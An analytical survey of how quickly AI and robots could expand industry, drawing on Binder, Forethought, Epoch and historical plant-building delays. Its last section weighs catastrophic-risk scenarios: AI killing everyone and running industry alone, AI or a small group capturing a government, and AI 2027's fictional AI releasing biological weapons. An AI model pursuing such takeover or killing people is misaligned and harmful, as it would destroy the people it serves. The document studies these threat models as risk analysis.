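All these figures are based on machines using the methods people used in 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that better-suited methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. Companies would no longer need offices, canteens or payroll departments. They could also build cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years has little advantage in an economy that will be thousands of times larger after ten years. Some older methods that use more labour and less equipment would become attractive again. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with expensive equipment, and as a result the growth rate it could reach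 with free labour has more than halved since 1947.

Construction delays matter more as production methods improve. An industrial base that could copy itself in a year, but faces a two-year construction delay, doubles in about 1.6 years. Making it ten times as productive cuts the doubling time to about seven and a half months, whereas without the delay the doubling time would fall tenfold. An AI system that designed much more productive machines but did not speed up construction would therefore lose most of the benefit.

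### The first doubling

Today's economy has few capable robots and makes far more consumer goods than machine tools, so it couldn't start growing at these rates immediately. In the simplest version of Binder's transition model, investors build a small automated sector that reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate *g*. The rest of the economy stays the same size and contributes a fraction *f* of its output each year. If the automated sector needs capital worth *v* years of its output, total output doubles after

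*T* = (1/*g*) · ln(1 + *g* · *v*/*f*).

The time to the first doubling depends on the logarithm of *f*, so even large changes in *f* have a modest effect on it. With *g* at 0.6 and *v* at 3, contributing 13% of output gives a first doubling after 4.5 years, and contributing 0.1% gives one after 12.5 years. Binder's figures are about five and twelve years. Cutting the contribution 130-fold delays the doubling by only eight years because the automated sector soon pays for nearly all of its own growth. Contributing 1.4%, the share of American GDP that now goes into AI data centres and their equipment, would give a first doubling after about eight years.

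The 13% is roughly the share the United States now invests in physical capital, including housing, so reaching that share would mean diverting nearly all of that investment. The simple version also assumes that investors can buy whatever mix of goods the new sector needs. If machine tools are scarce, spending more on them mostly raises their price.

A more detailed version divides the economy into 71 industries and calculates the fastest way to shift production among them without cutting anyone's consumption. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it starts small and receives most of the investment. Electricity is slower, taking about four years to double and about two more to double again, because power stations need a lot of capital and the economy already uses a great deal of power. Scrapping shops and offices for parts would save a few months at most.

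These times count from the point when machines can already do every job. They also assume a planner who always invests in the right industry, whereas real investors would make mistakes and might wait to see whether the first robot factories made money.

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy all the output. For several years the main buyers would be other producers, because most of the output would be machines for making more machines. After that, growth would depend on whether owners wanted to keep expanding. Binder expects them to, because companies and countries that reinvested less would fall behind, including militarily.

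### How quickly robots could copy themselves

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also concludes that the number of robots could at first double in about a year. It predicts that human workers directed by AI will raise output before that stage, and gives two estimates for the robots.

The first method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar cut this to a year or less because they think AI management could make the same equipment two to four times as productive. Binder and a colleague suggested this method to them, so the agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it appears. The method also leaves out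 the capital in the mines and power stations that supply the factories.

The second estimate starts from a manual worker's pay of about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, at the speed of the best workers, might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But today's robot prices are based on spreading the cost of a factory over many years, and doubling in five months would require building new factories in weeks. Allowing for this raises the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

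Davidson and Hadshar call the work rough, and in one place give the initial doubling time as "a few years". The most recent doubling of the number of robots in the world took six years.

They expect robots to double faster as they become cheaper to make. Costs in many industries halve after production has doubled somewhere between one and ten times, and they guess that one to five doublings would be enough for robots. If it takes three, the first three doublings last a year each, the next three last six months each, and the three after that last three months each. The total time is

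3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years,

however many doublings there are. Since nothing can double infinitely often in six years, the pattern must break down at some point, and the calculation can't say when.

It may break down early, because much of the evidence comes from industries that learned to save labour, as the Liberty shipyards did. An automated economy would already have cheap labour, so it would need to learn to save capital instead. American industry has done the opposite since 1947, although it had little reason to save capital while labour was the more expensive input.

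### Fruit flies, rats and plastic solar panels

Forethought uses animal populations to estimate how fast the number of robots could eventually double. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Both have brains and can move around and handle objects, so it is physically possible for complicated things to copy themselves this quickly.

But flies and rats eat food that other organisms have made, and they build their young without metals or computer chips. A robot economy would have to refine its own materials and generate its own power. Some algae live on sunlight and double in a couple of hours, but they can't carry power over long distances or hold up anything large.

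A more direct argument uses the energy payback time of solar panels, which is how long a panel takes to generate as much energy as it took to make. If an economy runs on panels with a payback time of a year, it can't grow faster than a continuous rate of 100% a year, because building panels at that rate would already use all the energy the existing panels generate.

Ordinary solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, mainly because they contain enough material to last for decades. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes a panel meant to last only one year. It is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers lay over soil, with two light-absorbing layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots would unroll it across the ground and staple it down. The whole system, including iron batteries for the night and a 1,000 km power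 line, would generate the energy used to make it in about ten days.

The factories that make the system also take energy to build. Including them, the daily growth rate *r* can't exceed the solution of

10.4*r* + 154*r*² = 1.

The first term is the energy used directly to make panels, batteries and power lines, and the second is the energy used to build the factories. The second term grows with the square of *r* because a faster-growing economy has newer factories, which have had less time to make up for the energy used to build them. Solving for *r* gives about 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days, or 16 days after allowing for construction time. Different versions of the system give doubling times between about ten days and a month.

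Some of the technology is unproven at this scale. Researchers have tested one of the battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Binder also used an AI model to estimate how light each factory could be.

Even if the solar power system worked perfectly, the whole economy would not necessarily double in weeks. With today's production methods adapted for robots, making energy free would only raise the maximum growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder acknowledges that robots, vehicles and chips might also limit it, even with better technology, because their supply chains are long and hard to analyse from physics alone.

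### Tasks that stay with people

Binder's calculation starts after machines have taken over every job that production needs. Jones and Tonetti give historical reasons to think that the last few jobs matter a great deal. In their model, a product needs many tasks, and the slowest ones limit output. They estimate that 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. An AI system that designed a much better kiln would likewise add little if the plant still had to wait for people to repair the kiln.

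Erdil and Besiroglu offer a way to estimate how much partial automation could achieve. Suppose that machines do most tasks in unlimited quantities and people move to the fraction *f* that remain. Output then rises by a factor of

*f*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*).

The parameter *ρ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. It is negative here, and lower values mean that substitution is harder.

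| Share of tasks left to people | No substitution | Difficult substitution (*ρ* = −2) | Easier substitution (*ρ* = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 400 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 100 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times |

Each of these is a one-off increase, so the economy's growth rate depends on how long it takes. An eightfold increase works out to 30% growth a year over eight years, but only 11% over twenty.

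Binder answers the objection with the most cautious case in the table. If people had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and by then someone would probably have automated the remaining tasks. This argument holds only if people who lose other jobs can do the remaining ones. If nobody could switch, and more automated work couldn't substitute for the human tasks, output would not rise at all, because the same people would still be doing the same twentieth of the work. A shop assistant might learn to load trucks in a week but couldn't quickly learn to install chip-making equipment, and TSMC lacked workers with that skill in Arizona.

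*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth from Epoch AI, lets users choose whether displaced workers move smoothly to other tasks or leave the workforce for good. Users can also make it costly to add capital quickly. But the model places all tasks on a single scale of difficulty, so it can't represent AI that designs machines very well but struggles to fix them.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, separates mental from physical work. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, can be very hard for machines. In Bara's example, mental and physical work contribute equally to output, and computing supply grows by about 22% a year. Machines can do all the mental work after 11.5 years but need 92 years to take over the physical work. In between, output grows at about half the rate of computing, or roughly 10% a year, which is still faster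 than the East Asian tigers grew.

The 92-year estimate appears to rest on a unit error. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² operations per second, but the example uses 10²² per year, which is some 30 million times less. Correcting this would cut the time needed to automate physical work to about six years. The example also assumes only half a million workers, and with three billion the time would rise to about 50 years. The example is therefore no use as a forecast, though Bara is right that physical work could hold back growth long after AI has mastered design.

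### Land, energy and minerals

Limited land and sunlight could end very fast growth in an economy that makes its own workers, but they wouldn't prevent it from starting, because the limits are far above today's output. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the world could use about a thousand times as much energy as it does now before it ran out of sunlight, and could build on nearly a hundred times as much land. Unless land were used more efficiently, the shortage of it would limit output to about a hundred times today's level. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach that limit in under 18 years, and one that doubled every year would reach it in less than seven.

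Binder finds that minerals matter little, since mining accounts for only about 1% of output. As the best deposits run out, copper mines might need two or three times as much capital for each tonne, but more expensive metals would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year. Oil is more of a problem, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil.

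Running everything on electricity instead would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 years to about 1.4 with nuclear power or 1.5 with solar. The solar figure assumes only four hours of battery storage. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed out that this is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. Solar growth with 2030 technology would therefore be slower than this estimate, whether factories used more batteries or shut down at night.

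Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation and AI systems that are too unreliable to use. They consider most unlikely to prevent growth of 30% a year. On construction, for instance, they note that China has managed 15% in its best years, so the pace would only have to double. They give about even odds that widespread automation will lead to 30% growth by the end of the century. That threshold is much lower than Binder's result, so their estimate doesn't support the claim that an economy could double every year.

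### How far to trust the input-output results

A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Even the claim that a doubling time of about a year is possible depends on some generous assumptions.

The tables record dollars, which are an imperfect substitute for physical quantities such as tonnes of steel or numbers of gears. For example, Ireland's figures give a doubling time of only seven months, because foreign companies report profits there that they earned elsewhere, which makes Irish factories appear far more productive than they are. The American data probably contain smaller errors of the same kind, since an industry that charges high prices seems to need little capital for each dollar of output.

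Even a table with 398 industries is too coarse to reveal every shortage. The supply of planetary reducers, for example, tightly limits how many humanoid robots the world can make, but this shortage would not appear in a table that groups reducers with other gears and drives. One reader thought that advanced chips would be the tightest limit. Binder replied that chips make up too small a share of capital to slow growth much, but conceded that such a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. A small share of spending is weak evidence that something is easy to expand, because one missing component can stop a whole production line.

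The tables also describe average existing plants, while a fast-growing economy would consist mostly of new ones. New plants could be better, since the best tenth of American factories produce at least 50% more from the same inputs than the average factory. But they may also cost more than the values in the tables. Government statisticians value equipment after subtracting depreciation, so a ten-year-old kiln might be counted at half the price of a new one even if it makes just as much clinker. If all the machines in the two-industry economy were counted at half their price when new, the stock would cost $400 to build instead of $200, and growth would fall from 40% to between 20% and 25%.

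Binder also assumes that robots can run every plant as well as experienced workers from the first day. Workers in Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machines but no training took more than two years to get any measurable benefit. AI systems could learn faster and copy what they learned to every other plant, but each new process would have to run for a while before there was anything to copy. A year of learning has much the same effect as a year of extra construction. If an industrial base can copy itself in a year and materials normally wait six months, adding a year of learning raises the doubling time from 1.0 to 1.4 years.

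Slow starts would also reduce output far more than they do today. In an economy that doubles every year, at least half of all plant is less than a year old. If plants averaged 60% of their rated output in their first year, the economy would produce a fifth less than its equipment could. In an economy growing by 3% a year, the same slow starts would reduce output by only a few per cent, because most plant is more than a year old.

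The later parts of *The AI Industrial Explosion* allow for some of this by adding time to commission plants in difficult industries such as chips, which barely changes the result. But they use the fastest building times on record and leave out the years that customers now wait for transformers and turbines, on the grounds that time in a queue is not production time. Leaving out the wait is reasonable only once the economy has expanded its transformer factories.

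The first part also puts the best current time for building a large factory at six months, because it counts the 168 working days reported for Tesla's Shanghai plant as calendar days.

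## Which historical limits advanced AI would remove

The fastest growth in Binder's model depends on robots that can do every job in a plant. AI systems that can design, plan and teach will probably arrive well before such robots, so for some years people would still build and run the plants. AI would help these people much more with some of the historical limits than with others.

### Know-how

Chinese steel plants that received Soviet machines without training got no measurable benefit for two years. An AI system could coach every worker at such a plant at once, in their own language, through a headset or glasses.

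*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in a cleanroom, where researchers make tiny electronic devices. The researchers filmed experts at work and matched the recordings to the steps of the written procedure. Novices then wore goggles that showed them what to do next and warned them of mistakes. People who had only the manual often did the steps of an etching process in the wrong order or failed to finish. Those with the goggles were as productive as a typical experienced user. In another task, novices wearing the goggles coated a disc with a thin film and got the thickness within the target range on the first attempt.

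The comparison overstates the goggles' benefit, because people don't normally learn cleanroom work from a manual alone. A human instructor might have done just as well. The tasks were also short, and experts already knew how to do them.

AI helped much less in a larger trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, such as growing cells. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use leading AI models. Nobody showed them how to do the work, and they had to choose their own materials. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

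The AI group did do better at growing cells. About 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

The mid-2025 models often recommended the wrong materials, a mistake today's models would probably make less often. But both groups found YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including the AI models, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one.

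The cleanroom system could watch people work and compare them with experts. Hong's participants had to describe or photograph their problems, and a novice may not know which details matter. AI coaching therefore looks most promising for spreading know-how that somebody already has. A pioneer plant has no experts to film, so its first crew would have to learn by trial, even with an AI system to help interpret the results. Every later plant could then use what that crew learned.

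Following instructions is also different from learning a skill. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a paper on smart glasses, recommends checking whether people remember what they were taught and can do it without the glasses. A plant owner may not mind if workers can't, as long as the glasses keep working. But the trained Chinese plants gained most in the long run by adopting new methods, and workers who only follow prompts might be worse at adopting them unless the AI system suggested the improvements.

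Workers might also find constant coaching annoying. In *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of hands-on laboratory work, scientists generally wanted an AI assistant to stay in the background unless they were about to make a serious mistake.

There is less evidence from factories. The randomised trials in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) involved people such as consultants, web developers and customer-service agents, whose work is mostly on screens.

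### Organisation

The Ajaokuta steelworks failed largely because nobody coordinated the mine, the railways and the builders. An AI system could have tracked all the contracts and noticed in 1979 that nobody had ordered the railway, but it could not have made the government pay for it.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how much more people could produce if AI directed their work. They multiply three gains:

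2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) = 12,

which they round to about ten. The first figure draws on studies of mostly manual jobs, in which a worker three standard deviations above average, roughly the best in 700, produced 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as an average one. The second draws on studies in which firms two standard deviations above average were 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. For the third, they assume that many people would move into physical work once AI could do their office jobs.

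The first two gains overlap, since some firms are productive partly because they have good workers. Good firms may also have better equipment, which AI advice can't supply quickly, and some of the best workers are stronger or more dexterous. In the randomised experiment near Mumbai, management consulting raised productivity by only about 17%. AI advice could be better and last longer, but it would have to be far more effective to triple output.

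Extra workers also need machines. In the model of China's catch-up, capital and labour have equal weight, so twice as many workers who are each twice as productive would only double output if they had to share the existing machines. Better-run firms would bring the total gain to about sixfold, or 3.4-fold using the low end of the range for gains from better-run firms. These estimates may be too low, since many factories stand idle at night and could use the extra workers for another shift.

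A sixfold gain would still be enormous, but it could happen only once. Spread over ten years, it would mean growth of about 20% a year.

Researchers disagree about how quickly organisations would change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will matter more to how fast society is transformed. The forecasting group AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly bypassing their institutions. But a doctor can start using a chatbot alone, whereas rebuilding a production line takes a whole company, and the group accepts that industry has more barriers.

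### Testing new designs

Companies normally test a new process in a small pilot plant before they build a full-sized one. If simulation could replace those tests, it might save much of the 25 months that research took on average in RAND's study.

RAND's equation gives a rough idea of how much better simulation would help. For the cement works with three new steps, it predicted 43.8% of rated output, with only 40% of the balances taken from existing plants. Suppose a simulation made the remaining 60% just as reliable. The prediction would rise to

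43.8 + 0.33 × 60 = 63.6%.

A copy of existing works would reach 96.8%. Most of the remaining gap comes from the new steps. To close it, the simulation would also have to predict mechanical problems such as clogged chutes.

In science, AI has already made testing a more common bottleneck. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may overrepresent frequent AI users. A growing backlog doesn't mean research has slowed, and it might even help if AI can pick out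 the hypotheses most worth testing.

Fields differ in how easily researchers can check a result. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but checking a new protein requires making it and testing it in a living system. Hall quotes James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who builds AI research systems, as saying that automated laboratories can handle "mostly some chemistry experiments". *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will accelerate fields at different rates, depending on how well each field can remove delays in checking results.

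Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 98% of the scientists they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The respondents were on a ChatGPT plan for academics, so they were probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists. Over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT were for reading and writing, tasks that do not replace running a pilot plant.

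Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) models how much faster research could go if AI did everything except the physical work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that output would rise 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields, but only three- to fourfold in laboratory sciences, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If that work took as long as it does now, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to 2.5-fold. The model gives a higher figure, presumably because it assumes better analysis can replace some experiments. With current AI, the estimate for chemistry is only 1.41-fold. None of these estimates fully includes the cost of equipment and materials.

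If industrial research sped up as much as laboratory science in Anthropic's model, the 25 months would shrink to about seven. This estimate is probably optimistic, because a laboratory can produce three times as many results by running more experiments at once, without finishing any of them sooner. An engineer who needs to know whether a kiln lining will last a year may have to run the kiln for a year, or find a faster test that gives the same answer.

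An AI system that learned more from each test would need fewer tests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand testing only as quickly as safety allowed. The AI Futures Project replied that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so future AI might learn from much less data. Similarly, an AI system might need three runs of a pilot plant where engineers now need thirty, although each run would take as long as before.

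### Skilled workers

Coaching helps little when there are too few people to coach. Where installers are scarce, as they were for TSMC in Arizona, AI might train new ones faster or control robots that do some of the work.

InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a podcast interview, describes the views of Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who now runs the factory-automation company Arda. McGrew thinks today's robot arms are precise enough for 90% of factory tasks and mainly lack good software. He expects robots to manage factories sooner than homes because factories are much more controlled.

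Lin and colleagues are less optimistic about robots in cleanrooms. They gave people goggles instead because they thought existing robots could not safely carry out long, delicate procedures. These views are compatible, since a robot arm that fits the same part all day has an easier job than a technician who installs or repairs a different machine each week.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the large gains from partial automation depend on people who lose factory jobs becoming installers and repairers. AI coaching could therefore matter most for installation and repair, even though they are harder to teach than a fixed procedure.

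### Equipment and construction

McGrew argues that even a superhuman designer would soon run short of equipment. An AI system might be able to design a Dyson sphere, a vast structure for collecting the Sun's energy. But building a factory that makes bulldozers first requires bulldozers to clear the site.

McGrew expects fully automated research to bring a large one-off jump in the value researchers get from their chips, followed by another shortage of hardware. He bases this partly on his experience at OpenAI, where he found that the supply of chips held back research more than the number of engineers did. He estimates that researchers now get about 35% of the value they could from their chips. Fully automated research might raise that to 90%, or about 2.6 times as much, but going from 90% to 99% would add only another 10%.

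In industry, however, a one-off improvement in the use of equipment could raise growth permanently. If a tiger economy got 2.6 times as much output from the same capital, the investment formula would give growth of about 29% a year instead of 8.3%, because each year's larger output would pay for more new plant. This works only if there are enough workers or robots to run the new plant. The world already has plenty of bulldozers, so the harder question is how quickly it could make more of whatever ran short.

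AI could ease such shortages by letting existing factories switch products quickly. McGrew says a conventional automated line takes about half a year to build and becomes useless when the shape of a part changes. With manual production, a company can retrain workers in a day and introduce a new design within a week. Arda wants to change over automated lines in a week too. If it succeeds, a car-parts factory might switch to making reducers for robots, much as American car makers switched to tanks during the Second World War.

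The summary gives a more modest example of Arda's progress. With Arda's software, an engineer at the defence company Anduril simulated the assembly of an actuator, a part that makes a machine move, in 90 minutes instead of several days. That speeds up planning, but Anduril still has to install and test the production line.

AI designers could also avoid scarce parts, for example by redesigning a factory to need smaller transformers. But a new substitute may make the factory a pioneer plant and cause more delay than it saves.

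Construction companies could save time if AI gave them correct drawings on schedule, since late and faulty drawings cause much of the rework in chemical projects. Factories in China are often built in under a year, so construction does not physically have to take two years. Building one in much less than six months would probably require robots, or large sections made elsewhere as they were for the Liberty ships.

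### Finance and permission

Investors already put huge sums into AI data centres, so they would probably fund AI designs they expected to be very profitable. The first plant would be the hardest to finance, because a bank can't tell from a drawing whether a plant will run at 44% or 97% of its rated capacity. Northvolt ran out of money while still trying to make good batteries. Lenders might trust AI designs sooner if earlier ones had performed as predicted.

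A whole economy faces a different limit, because it can invest only what people don't consume. Better designs raise the return on investment, but people won't necessarily save more as a result.

Of the historical limits, official approval may be the one where AI's effect is hardest to predict. An AI system could write a planning application in an afternoon, but the law might still give the public ten working days to comment, as in Shanghai. At Barakah, the first reactor got its licence nearly two years after builders had largely finished it. Staff training caused some of that delay, and AI might have shortened it.

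The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to use superintelligent systems to persuade officials to cut red tape. Kapoor and colleagues consider self-driving cars safer than human drivers but note that people have resisted them, so a good safety record may not be enough to overcome opposition. They still treat regulation as something that can change. Although they accept that clinical trials could delay new drugs for years, they want researchers to ask what prevents computer simulations from replacing some trials. Industrial regulators could ask what prevents simulations from replacing some pilot plants.

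Faster building could also provoke more opposition, as data centres did in Lordstown. A government that believed it was in a military race might override it, as governments have done in wartime.

### Forecasts of technical progress

Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. To compare forecasts, Cotra suggests asking how many years of progress, at the pace of the last two decades, those fields would then make in each calendar year.

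People who expect the fastest progress assume that AI will first spend some months improving itself. Those who expect slower progress think AI can't improve itself that quickly without also automating physical work, including chip production, so transforming the world would take several years. Both views concern technology, and output would take longer to follow.

Denain and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, want researchers to take one technology at a time, define it precisely, state what the AI systems can do and what equipment they have, and then estimate how long development would take. They know of only one public example, Binder's solar power system. To defend this kind of forecasting, they cite Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space. He was right about what was possible, but his calculation was far from a finished design, and the first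 rocket reached space 41 years later.

### Why the models and history disagree

In Binder's model, a fully automated economy doubles its output every one to three years, while the East Asian tigers took eight to ten. The modeled economy grows faster mainly because it can make as many workers as it needs and reinvests most or all of its output, whereas in East Asia people did the work and consumed much of the output. This is true even though Binder's main calculation assumes production methods stay as they were in 2017, while East Asia's improved quickly.

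The investment formula can account for most of the difference. The East Asian economy in the earlier example, which invests 40% of its output, doubles every 8.7 years. If machines did all the work and their owners reinvested everything, it would double every 2.8 years. Also halving the capital needed per unit of output would cut the doubling time to 1.4 years.

More realistic assumptions raise the doubling time again. If every plant opened a year after its owner paid for it, the doubling time would rise from 1.4 years to 2.0. If people also consumed half of the output, it would be 3.5 years. If, in addition, every plant ran at 66% of its rated capacity instead of 94%, as RAND's plants with new steps did on average, it would be 4.9 years.

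The biggest change, from 8.7 years to 2.8, depends on machines replacing workers. The tigers could not have achieved it by saving more, because they would have run out of people to run the extra plants. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how fast a fully automated economy could grow. For the same reason, Binder's results are a poor guide to the years when AI can design plants but people still have to build and run them.

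### Low, middle and high assumptions

The table applies Denain and Ho's approach to a large plant, with the assumption that AI produces complete drawings in no time.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the process | None, for a copy of a proven plant | 7 months: Merrow and colleagues' average, shortened using the laboratory estimate in Radar Digital | 25 months: Merrow and colleagues' average |
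| Site work and permits | 6 months: Tesla in Shanghai, from deal to groundbreaking | 14 months: Merrow and colleagues' average for project definition | 31 months: Barakah, from contract to first concrete |
| Construction and first output | 8 months: Denain and Rivière's figure for Tesla in Shanghai | 31 months: Merrow and colleagues' average for construction and start-up | 44 months: TSMC in Arizona |
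| **Total latency** | **14 months** | **52 months** | **100 months** |
| Ramp-up | 4 months: Pohang, from The Korea Times | 12 months: Merrow and colleagues' plants with no new steps | 48 months: Togliatti |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 1.2 years: Binder, with full reinvestment | 2.2 years: Binder, with some consumption | 8.2 years: Young's figure for South Korea |

The low latency is realistic only for a proven process in a place with cooperative officials and nearby suppliers. The high latency combines delays from several difficult projects, and few plants would have all of them. The ramp-up in the middle column is optimistic, because it depends on seven months of testing making a new process run as smoothly as a proven one. Even so, the plant would take more than four years to produce anything, mostly because of site work and construction.

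The low and middle doubling times apply only once machines can do every job and the economy has built up the right industries. In Binder's model, the first doubling takes about five to twelve years, depending on how much people invest. Until machines can do every job, South Korea's 8.2 years is a better initial estimate, though AI-directed workers might shorten it.

A long delay slows growth only to the extent that it ties up equipment and materials. Taking an extra year to finish a half-built factory ties up a lot of both. Testing a better cement plant design for a year in a small pilot plant uses very little of either, so it delays the full-size plant without slowing economic growth much.

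## What building speed means for catastrophic-risk scenarios

Some of the catastrophes people fear from advanced AI would require factories, robots and power stations that don't exist yet. Slow construction would delay these, but not the ones that could happen with existing equipment.

### Which scenarios need new industry

If an AI system killed everyone today, it would probably soon stop running, because nobody would repair the power stations or replace worn-out chips. The research group AI Impacts makes this point about a scenario in which everybody on Earth dies in the same second.

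To outlive people, AI systems would need to be self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra defines this as having enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing without any human work, mental or physical. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra considered this plausible within five to ten years, or between 2031 and 2036. The industrial base would have to be broad as well as large. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson notes that no country could make advanced chips alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity.

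The need for industry restrains only an AI that wants to survive. One that misjudged its position, or that obeyed a human attacker, could still kill a great many people. According to the technology news site The Sociable, RAND researchers consider several conditions necessary for AI to cause human extinction, including the aim of doing so, a way to act in the physical world, and a way to survive without human maintainers. People could provide the physical help, so releasing a pathogen might take only an existing laboratory, but the AI would need an industrial base to survive afterwards.

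An AI that took control without killing people wouldn't need one either, since people would go on running the power stations.

| Scenario | New industry needed | Effect of slow building |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone and carries on alone | A complete base, from mines to chip plants | Long delay |
| One country outproduces all others | A great deal, though people can help run it | Delay, and a smaller lead |
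| AI or a small group captures a government | Little | Little |
| Engineered pandemic | Perhaps one laboratory | Little |
| Attack on computer networks | None | None |

### The industrial timeline in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known scenario in which AI builds an industrial base and then kills everyone. It has two endings, and in the one where companies and governments keep racing, industry develops as follows.

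| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best people at every mental task |
| 2028 | America and China set up special economic zones, where they waive regulations and AI plans production |
| End of 2028 | The zones make a million robots a month |
| Late 2029 | The zones are overcrowded, so governments allow more around the world |
| Early 2030 | Robots and factories fill the zones and large parts of the ocean |
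| Mid-2030 | The AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons |

The scenario gives no date for when industry stops needing people, but this must happen by mid-2030, because the machines keep expanding after nearly everyone is dead.

People do much of the early work. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and high pay attracts workers who have lost other jobs. The AI directs them through phones and glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the zones would double their output in about a year in isolation, but that they grow faster because they can trade with everyone else. The one-year figure is close to Binder's estimate for a fully automated economy.

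The first year is much harder to reconcile with the historical record. Denain and Rivière's forecast starts from about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. To reach a million robots a month, or 12 million a year, the zones would have to raise output about 60-fold in a year. Synthetic rubber, the fastest of Denain and Rivière's wartime cases, grew less than fivefold a year. The comparison is imperfect because the scenario counts robots of every kind, and a superintelligence might design robots that are much easier to make.

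If output then doubled every year, the zones would build about 32 million more robots by mid-2030. Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate that one robot might do the work of six people, so these robots could replace about 190 million workers. That is a small part of the world's workforce, but a machine economy does not need teachers or waiters. The robots might be enough to run a smaller industrial base that can maintain and copy itself. Filling large parts of the ocean would take much faster doubling.

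The dates in AI 2027 were never firm. Its authors explained in November 2025 that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

### Kaveh's objection

Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and only a few vague paragraphs to how everyone dies. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, accepts that superintelligence is possible but objects to treating the world like a chessboard, on which the cleverer player always wins. Kaveh argues that hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated worldwide attack unnoticed.

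In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), the engineer George Hotz makes a similar argument from experience. His company, comma, sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone, and he describes suppliers sending the wrong part and components failing after 20 minutes. Shipping from China takes three weeks and making a chip takes three months, no matter how intelligent the customer is.

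Delays of that length would not prevent very fast growth. If an industrial base could copy itself in a year, and all its materials had to wait for both the chip and the ship, its doubling time would rise from about eight months to eleven. Binder's tables already include the trucks, ships and railways that each industry uses. Wrong and faulty parts are harder to allow for, because each one may add another few weeks and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. The pioneer plants in RAND's study suggest there could be many.

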